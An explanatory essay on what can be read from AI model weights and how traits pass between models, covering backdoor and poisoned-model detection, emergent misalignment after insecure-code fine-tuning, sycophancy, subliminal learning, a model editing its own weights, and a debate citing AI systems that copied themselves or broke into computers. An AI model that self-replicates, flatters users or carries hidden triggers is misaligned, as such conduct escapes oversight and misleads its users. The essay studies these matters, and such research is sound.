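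### What GPT-6 Astra could do

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. They had given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked what each network did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists their results. Without tools, Astra worked out which game each of four networks played and whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles. Using a programming tool, it also identified the language of each of three small text models from their middle layers alone.

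In one experiment, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights. The model had scored only 7.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and it often repeated itself until its reply reached the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two of the model's layers added to its internal activity. It removed this pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the total. The model's score rose to 48.1 percent, and the share of replies that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 percent.

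Astra could also run Qwen up to 50 times on batches of practice problems, so it did not do this by reading the weights alone. It also taught Qwen little mathematics. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes the gain to stopping the loops and finds that the gain shrinks sharply when Qwen's replies are sampled with other settings.

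Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7 percent to between 51 and 58 percent, depending on how often it could run the model. Unlike the earlier edit, Claude's changed only the output stage, making the choice of words more random and adjusting how readily the model wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21 or 22 percent. Two quite different changes to the weights therefore had much the same effect, as the milk-digesting mutations do.

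The Hindustan Times compared ordinary model design to natural selection, and Astra's edits to genetic engineering. This comparison fits the mapping in which weights are the genotype, because an edit changes them directly. But genetic engineers can insert a gene and see what happens without understanding everything it does. Similarly, a successful edit is only partial evidence that a model understands the weights it edits. Successful editing may also be atypical. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks and found that they could read small networks without running them but couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

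### What the readings relied on

Goworek and her colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced the game result. Astra and Claude each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. They must therefore have used the weights, though most of the information they used was in the first layer.

Each game took place on a 10 by 10 grid, and the prompt specified which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If no obstacle ever appeared in a cell during training, the weights for an obstacle in that cell kept their small starting values. The larger weights therefore showed where things had appeared. A heatmap of the weights shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom row or the maze in Pac-Man.

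To test whether Astra could read more than this picture, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT researchers hadn't used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier, briefly trained network used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player was an asteroid that had to dodge a spaceship's bullets and hit the ship. Astra located the target and the hazards, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger every time.

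Kundu's networks played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly identified which bytes mattered most to the network, then matched them to published maps of Atari memory that it remembered. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no map that fitted them, and got all five attempts wrong. As a control, Kundu reordered the hidden units, which changed the networks' outputs by less than 0.00001. Claude then named the game about as often, in 6 of 8 attempts.

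*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) uses controls designed to separate reading weights from remembering. Ahmed trained small networks of about 125,000 weights to classify images, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as text, with no tools and no way to run them. One set of networks was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs in ten classes. In its standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude named the collection with 90 percent confidence and pointed to a real pattern in the last layer that separated vehicles from animals.

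Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was as accurate as before, and Claude found the two groups at their new positions. However, it assumed the standard order still applied, so its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. For instance, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. In a second control, Ahmed shuffled the values within each array of weights, which reduced the network's accuracy to 8 percent. Claude's confidence fell to 45 percent and it noticed that the two groups were missing, but it still guessed CIFAR-10, partly because the collection is so common.

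Claude made worse mistakes when the images were less familiar. It thought that a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.6 percent accuracy was sorting pictures of animals. Claude noticed that a "dark green" feature increased the network's output for trees, and it called that output "frog".

Claude's arithmetic was often good. The networks kept a running estimate v of how much certain signals varied, starting at 1 and updating with

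v ← 0.9v + 0.1s,

where s is the variation in the latest batch of images. After three updates, the starting value still contributes 0.9³ = 0.729. Claude saw values near this in a network that had stopped training after three updates, and correctly inferred about three steps.

Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with memories of familiar data sets, and finds no evidence that it followed signals through the middle of the network. Most conditions had only one run, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader. The audit therefore measures what Claude did under hard conditions, not how much could be learned from the weights. Relying on familiar cases can be reasonable. Biologists often guess what a new gene does from its resemblance to a known one, which works well unless the new gene does something different.

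### Networks that are easier to read

Weights are much easier to read when somebody wrote them to carry out a plan. In another of the MIT experiments, Astra wrote a network to play Breakout, with only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the rules to Claude and, separately, to Astra, and asked for an equivalent program. Neither could run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, and both showed that it followed the ball without using any information about the bricks. Ordinary training, by contrast, leaves nearly every weight with a small nonzero value and no plan to recover.

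Some researchers therefore train language models in which most weights are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights can be described briefly. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those places had in common. One weight, for example, mattered mainly near words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

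To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/(CE_∅ − CE₀).

CE₀ is the prediction error of the intact model, CE_∅ is the error without the weight, and CE_f is the error when the weight remains only in the described places. If removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.004, and keeping it only in the described places brings the error down to 2.001, the description recovers 75 percent of the weight's effect. To pass, a description had to recover at least 75 percent and cover no more than half of the text, and keeping the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25 percent.

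Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31 percent of the weights in sparse models have a description of the circumstances in which they matter. When they required descriptions to hold up reliably on ten further samples of text, the figures were 15 and 9.6 percent for two sparse models, and 1.5 and 0.4 percent for two ordinary models. These descriptions don't cover everything a weight does. They also come from running the model repeatedly with the weight removed, so even these weights can't be read from their values alone.

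A connection's size can be a misleading guide to a model's behaviour. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a model that could complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The researchers multiplied its weight matrices together to find how strongly each word fragment directly promoted each possible next one. The strongest connection from "IN" was to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. A small model has to fit many connections into shared weights, and some are by-products of this sharing that other parts of the model usually outweigh. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the connections hardly affected the model's predictions, but identifying them required running it on hundreds of millions of fragments.

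A better approach may be to look for groups of weights that work together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a model with 67 million weights into simple parts that add up to the originals. They chose parts so that only a few were necessary for any one input, and tested this by removing the supposedly unnecessary ones in the combinations most likely to change the model's output. They then rewrote the parts that the model used to predict emoticons, and this had the effect they expected. Researchers using this method still learn what the parts do by running the model.

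### One change, many effects

Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. In the disease phenylketonuria, a damaged gene leaves the body unable to process phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Without treatment, the same damage can cause intellectual disability, seizures, and unusually fair skin and hair. Someone who knew only about the gene's effect on hair colour would struggle to predict the other effects of changing it.

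Language models can show something similar after fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate reached about 50 percent in the worst cases. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

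According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-weight coding version of Qwen. It did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the user gave an educational reason for requesting the same kind of insecure code. So insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Training on secretly flawed answers probably strengthened something more general, such as a tendency to harm the user, which then affected other answers.

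Fine-tuning changes a great many weights at once, so it is more like the earlier example of the birds than a mutation in one gene. The birds became heavier when selection favoured longer wings because the two traits shared a genetic basis. Similarly, the developers selected for one behaviour, and others changed with it. In both cases the main difficulty is knowing in advance which traits are connected. Betley and colleagues discovered the connection by asking the fine-tuned model questions, not by inspecting its weights.

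A network can be designed so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) let language models design a system for answering science questions and write its contents directly. The models chose a table with one fact per row. Deleting a random row changed, on average, about one of 3,530 answers, usually to a question that shared a word with that row. When the same kind of facts were put into a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the effects of edits no longer reliably stayed local. So far, though, the more readable design is also much less capable. The tables answered at most 54 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for a small pre-trained model after fine-tuning.

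An ordinary model can also be made to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this by training a small add-on for the fine-tuned model. This helps when the fine-tuning data are secret or too large to inspect, but the description comes from running the altered model.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

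Reading a model's weights would be most useful for finding behaviour that ordinary tests might miss, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The MIT researchers gave Astra pairs of small models, one honest and one sycophantic. Using the weights alone, Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model. When it had access to attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each earlier word as it runs, it succeeded with all three pairs.

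Kundu trained three similar pairs, and Claude identified the sycophant from the weights alone in all six attempts. It found that some late parts of one model were unusually good at copying answer labels such as "A" or "3", and reasoned that a sycophant has to copy the user's suggestion. This reasoning depended on the model's vocabulary, which Kundu had provided and Astra may not have had. With only three pairs, guessing would get all of them right one time in eight. Claude also named the attention head, a component that selects earlier words to draw on, where it thought the difference lay. Kundu then tested whether the named heads drew on the user's suggestion much more in the sycophant. None of the six answers from weights alone passed, while all six answers based on attention patterns did.

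In a harder test, Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular keyword, then gave Astra the weights of this model and a clean one. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 attempts. It did so by finding that some rarely used symbols had trained values in one model and still had their starting values in the other. All 10 attempts used the same pair of models and the same clue, so together they amount to one convincing case. When the poisoned model was instead made by training the clean model further, Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, a score that guessing would match or beat 17 percent of the time.

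Other tests used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra picked the adapter that made a model lie or run a scam over a harmless one in 23 of 32 attempts. It did no better than guessing when the adapter caused harmful behaviour only after a keyword. Astra never found the keyword or correctly described the harmful behaviour in these experiments.

### What DNA can predict

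Biologists face the same problem with DNA, and have two main ways around it. One is to learn what working DNA looks like. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It assigns a probability to a sequence, so researchers can score a mutation by

Δ = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence).

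A large drop in the likelihood that the DNA model Evo 2 assigns to a sequence after a mutation suggests that the mutation damages something evolution usually preserves. Evo 2 can distinguish harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90 percent accuracy. But it can't predict whether or when a particular woman will develop cancer.

The other approach is a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants:

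S = Σ β_j x_j,

where x_j is the number of copies of variant j that a person carries, and β_j is the average difference in the trait that goes with each copy. The largest score for height, from 2022, drew on data from about 5.4 million people and uses some 12,000 variants. It accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry and considerably less in other groups. If height has a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, knowing the score reduces it only to 7 × √0.6, or about 5.4 centimetres. For years of education, the best scores account for less than a fifth of the variation, and some of that reflects the homes people grow up in.

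Researchers estimate the numbers β_j by measuring the trait in people whose DNA they already have. They could do the same with AI by collecting many models, testing their behaviour and training a program to predict it from their weights. But a polygenic score works because a given position in one person's genome corresponds to the same position in nearly everyone else's. Weights don't correspond in this way across separate training runs, since the hidden units can come in any order. The approach is more promising for models fine-tuned from the same parent, because their hidden units share an order.

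So far, people and AI models have mostly read the same kinds of things from trained weights as Evo 2 reads from DNA. They can recognise a familiar type of network, see where its inputs matter and sometimes tell which of two models is abnormal. Researchers needed the training set-up or had to run the model to find out what an unfamiliar game's actions did, what set off a hidden behaviour or how far the effects of fine-tuning had spread. A geneticist may have to rely on DNA because a child hasn't grown up yet, but a developer can usually run a model at once. Reading weights would therefore help most with behaviour that appears only in contexts nobody thinks to try, but it has worked least well there.

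## How does inheritance in AI differ from inheritance in organisms?

Someone who can't read a model's behaviour from its weights can look at the models it came from, much as a doctor who can't find the cause of a disease in a patient's DNA can ask about the patient's parents. How much can be learned from these earlier models depends on how traits pass between models, which can happen in more ways than it does between animals.

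An animal receives its genes once, from its parents, and the Weismann barrier largely keeps anything the parents learned out of those genes. A model may start from another model's weights, from a mixture of several models' weights, or from random weights and an earlier model's training recipe. It may also train on text generated by another model, a process developers call distillation.

| Route | What the new model receives | Does it inherit what the old model learned in training? | Does it inherit changes that arose in use? |
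|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | All the weights | Yes | Only if someone also copies saved notes or conversations |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, which further training then changes | Mostly | Only if records of use become training data |
| Merging | A combination of several models' weights | Partly, from each parent | Only if they had already changed a parent's weights |
| Distillation | Another model's outputs, as training data | As much as the outputs convey | Yes, if they affected the outputs |
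| Reuse of a recipe | Architecture, code and settings, often with the data | No, unless the old model's outputs are in the data | No, with the same exception |

### Copying, fine-tuning and merging

A copied model has everything the original learned in training but nothing from its ordinary use, so a copy made after a million conversations is the same as one made before them.

A fine-tuned model starts with what it inherits from the original model and then changes. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what is inherited: the original model's knowledge, way of splitting text into fragments, associations, opinions and licence, along with things that are hard to see, such as memorised training text and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger). Renaming the model changes none of these. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026)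 compares knowledge to genes, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's knowledge but alters or forgets some of it.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, measured how well such acquired traits survive. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples. If a child inherits this increase, comparing the probabilities should reveal who descends from whom. For two models f and m and a task τ, the researchers calculated

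δ_τ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f),

where S is a model's average log probability per fragment on an example of the task. If f is the parent of m, δ should be large only for the task on which m trained last. Swapping the two models reverses the sign, which shows which came first. On 25 family trees, the method found the right parent 74 percent of the time when it used the original training examples. A random guess would be right at most one time in six. However, the researchers knew all the possible tasks, and no model was missing from the trees.

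Models inherit weaknesses in the same way. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that hostile prompts developed against a pre-trained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. The random numbers a model started with can also leave marks. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a method that used these marks to identify a model's descendants after further training on children's stories or computer code.

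Merging looks more like sexual reproduction, because a model can have two or more parents. In the simplest version, each weight of the child is a weighted average:

θ_child = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B,

where λ is the share that comes from parent A. Genes don't blend like this. A child gets a copy of nearly every gene from each parent, and the two copies stay separate, so the child can later pass on either one intact. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports that a merged model's internal features closely match the same kind of average of its parents' features. Developers can merge models without access to their training data, but a backdoor in one parent can pass to the child. *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes* notes that developers have also used evolutionary search to find good settings for a merge.

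Averaging can fail even when the parents behave identically. The earlier function max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3) has two hidden units, and swapping them leaves the function unchanged. But averaging the original weights with the swapped ones gives both units a threshold of 2 and an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network always outputs 0. Models fine-tuned from the same parent avoid this problem because their units are still in the same order.

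### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When a company reuses only a recipe, the new model doesn't inherit the old one's weights, but the old model's outputs can still reach it through the training data. Developers often do this on purpose, to give a small model the abilities of a larger one. It can also happen by accident, because the web increasingly includes text that models wrote, as Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*.

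In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when they seemed unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

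*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this, which is easiest to see when the teacher has acquired its trait through fine-tuning. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. One step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs, using squared error, changes its weights by

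ηJᵀJd.

The part of this step that lies in the direction of d is proportional to

dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. So the student moves partly towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer Jd, and the argument fails. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, because the student may reproduce other parts of d instead.

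When the trait comes from an instruction, the teacher's weights don't change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts largely through a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers stopped nearly all of the transfer, and adding it without any instruction caused transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher turns a preference into numbers in an almost arbitrary way, so only a student with very similar internal structures can recover the preference from them.

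This is inheritance through the phenotype, because the student receives only samples of the teacher's behaviour, not its weights or its recipe. A young bird that copies an adult's song also learns from a phenotype, but it copies the song it hears, whereas the student acquires a preference that no reader could find in the numbers. The instruction to love cats was only part of the teacher's context, yet it changed the student's weights, which any later copy will inherit. In Johannsen's pure lines, by contrast, a bean that grew heavy because of its place in the pod did not produce heavier descendants.

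Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The transfer was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on context. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named wolves in 50 percent of replies with that instruction and 13 percent without it. The untrained model named them in 9 percent.

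Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different initial weights. When the teacher and student were the same pre-trained Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, compared with 16 to 19 percent when the initial weights differed. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points with the same model and less than 2 with different initial weights.

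In a second family of models, OLMo, sharing the whole pre-trained model gave an advantage, but sharing only the initial random weights did not. So a shared starting point helps greatly but isn't necessary, and the pre-trained weights seem to matter more than the random ones. Most of these experiments used models with 160 million weights and simple preferences for animals, so they are a limited guide to what large models might pass on.

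Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait could survive repeated transfer. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned one generated. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new copy on the previous copy's numbers. Averaged over three lineages, the share of replies mentioning owls fell from 100 percent to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. After the first generation, each one kept on average about 90 percent of the previous rate. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. The researchers had chosen two of the three teachers because most of their outputs passed the filter, and the trait died out in a separate lineage whose teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers.

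Without the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations had still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test prompt. Similarly, a person can carry a gene variant that has no visible effect in them and pass it to a child in whom it has one. A test in one context can therefore miss an inherited trait that appears in another.

### A model that edits its own weights

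*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., November 2026) reported a more direct way for a model's experience to reach its weights. In the study, Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could inspect its weights and activations, write code to change the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to test the results. The software blocked gradient descent, so the model had to work out each change itself. The software also checked each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model could then submit or withdraw it.

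In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. It added 0.5 to one kind of weight throughout the model's linear-attention layers, after which fewer answers were cut off for length. Part of the gain probably came from completing answers, as in Astra's repair of a much smaller Qwen model, rather than from better mathematics. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

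A horse that tires on hills can't rewrite its genes so that its foals will climb better. The Qwen model did something close to this by editing its own weights, and anyone who copies or fine-tunes those weights will pass on the improvement. But each session started from the original weights, so the eighth session's edit didn't build on the earlier ones. The experiment shows that a model can make a heritable improvement to itself, but not yet that such improvements can accumulate over generations.

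### Breeding or evolution in the wild?

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in a 2026 paper that AI systems may soon evolve by natural selection in the full sense. In the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control weakens. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as has happened even in simple digital organisms. They propose restricting replication and treating model variants as genetic material.

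In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that AI is domesticated rather than feral. He builds on *The Selfish Machine*, in which he and Simon Friederich argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it.

| | Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Boudry |
|---|---|---|
| What is copied | Model variants, prompts and agent programs, which almost anyone can copy and some agents may copy themselves | Models and agents, which people choose to copy |
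| What varies them | Fine-tuning, merging, automated search and changes that AI systems write | Similar changes, under human direction |
| What selects them | Benchmarks and buyers, but also engagement, evasion of filters and, eventually, survival in the open | People's preferences, especially for helpful and obedient systems |

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think this brings AI closer to an ecosystem, but Boudry thinks it is still breeding, because people chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce. Boudry contrasts it with Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone setting a goal.

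Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls the whole process once developers release a model's weights. A company may select for obedience, a platform for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of breeders who produced different kinds of dog without a central plan. The comparison seems right about who selects, but it offers limited reassurance because a breeder may want a dangerous trait. Boudry accepts that such models could do harm but attributes it to human intentions, not blind evolution.

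Another disagreement is about testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their phenotypes, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss the failure is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 90 percent,

but a million conversations with customers would produce about ten failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also selected visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a breeder's mistake first appears in one litter, whereas a company can copy a faulty model to millions of users in a day.

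Both sides think AI systems that reproduced without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or broke into other computers to do so. Such copying is a necessary step towards an ecosystem, but evolution also requires heritable differences that affect how many copies each system leaves. A commenter on Boudry's first essay adds that an escaped AI would be like a feral dog rather than a wild animal, because it would start with the traits that people had bred into it.

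The dispute also affects what regulators would need to track. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent that cover adapters and merges as well as prompts, memories and tools. This follows from the test based on Hintze's replicators, in which a prompt belongs to the genotype if agents copy it, with its changes, and use it to set up the next agent.

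### What one model reveals about another

Clonal fish develop lasting differences even in nearly identical tanks, but exact copies of a model don't. Given the same complete input, the copies assign the same probabilities to every reply, apart from small rounding differences. A thousand tests on one copy therefore reveal as much as one test on each of a thousand copies, whereas a drug trial can't rely on a single patient. The copies also share their weaknesses, so a prompt that makes one misbehave will probably work on the others, much as one disease can destroy a whole field of cloned bananas.

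This inference depends on the input being the same. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models mentioned owls when given one opening instruction and never without it. Two copies with identical weights may also behave differently if they have saved notes about different users.

Models that are related but not identical are harder to compare. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) studied 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of training. In each test, the researchers showed the model a moral story, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and supplied the model's first verdict themselves. A user then disagreed or asked whether the model was sure, and they measured how likely the model was to change the verdict. In most lines, models already gave in to users before the later stages of training, but which questions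 made them give in usually depended on those stages.

To measure this, Huang and Cai tried to predict how much pressure would affect a released model's verdict on each of 240 questions. They first used a related model's answers without pressure, then added its answers under pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, adding the answers under pressure removed 85 percent of the remaining prediction error when they came from an earlier version of the same model, saved after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It removed only 19 percent when they came from a sibling, a model produced from the same base by different training.

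In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, by contrast, models with the same pre-trained weights were very much alike. But those models had also received the same safety fine-tuning, whereas Huang and Cai's sibling models had received different later training. Models with a shared base therefore seem to be reliably alike only when their later training is also similar.

Family trees can also mislead about which models are most alike. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that siblings were, on average, more alike than parents and children. Random mutations alone would produce the opposite pattern. If each child differs from its parent by an independent random change of squared size r², the squared distance between two siblings is 2r² on average. If developers also make the same change,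 of squared size c², to every child, the average squared distance from parent to child becomes c² + r², while the distance between siblings stays the same. Siblings are then more alike whenever c² is larger than r². One such shared change was from supporting many languages to supporting only English. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' tags and descriptions, not their behaviour, so their result is better evidence of how developers change models than of how those models behave.

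The recorded family tree may also be incomplete. Developers report a model's parents voluntarily, and Ogawa and colleagues point out that nobody checks these reports. A merged model has several parents, and a distilled one can have a teacher whose weights it never received. The "LLM DNA" of Wu and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these routes of inheritance. Someone who trusts a model because its base is reputable could therefore miss a trait that came from a merged model or from another model's outputs. To judge what the model might have inherited, they would need to know where both its initial weights and its training data came from.
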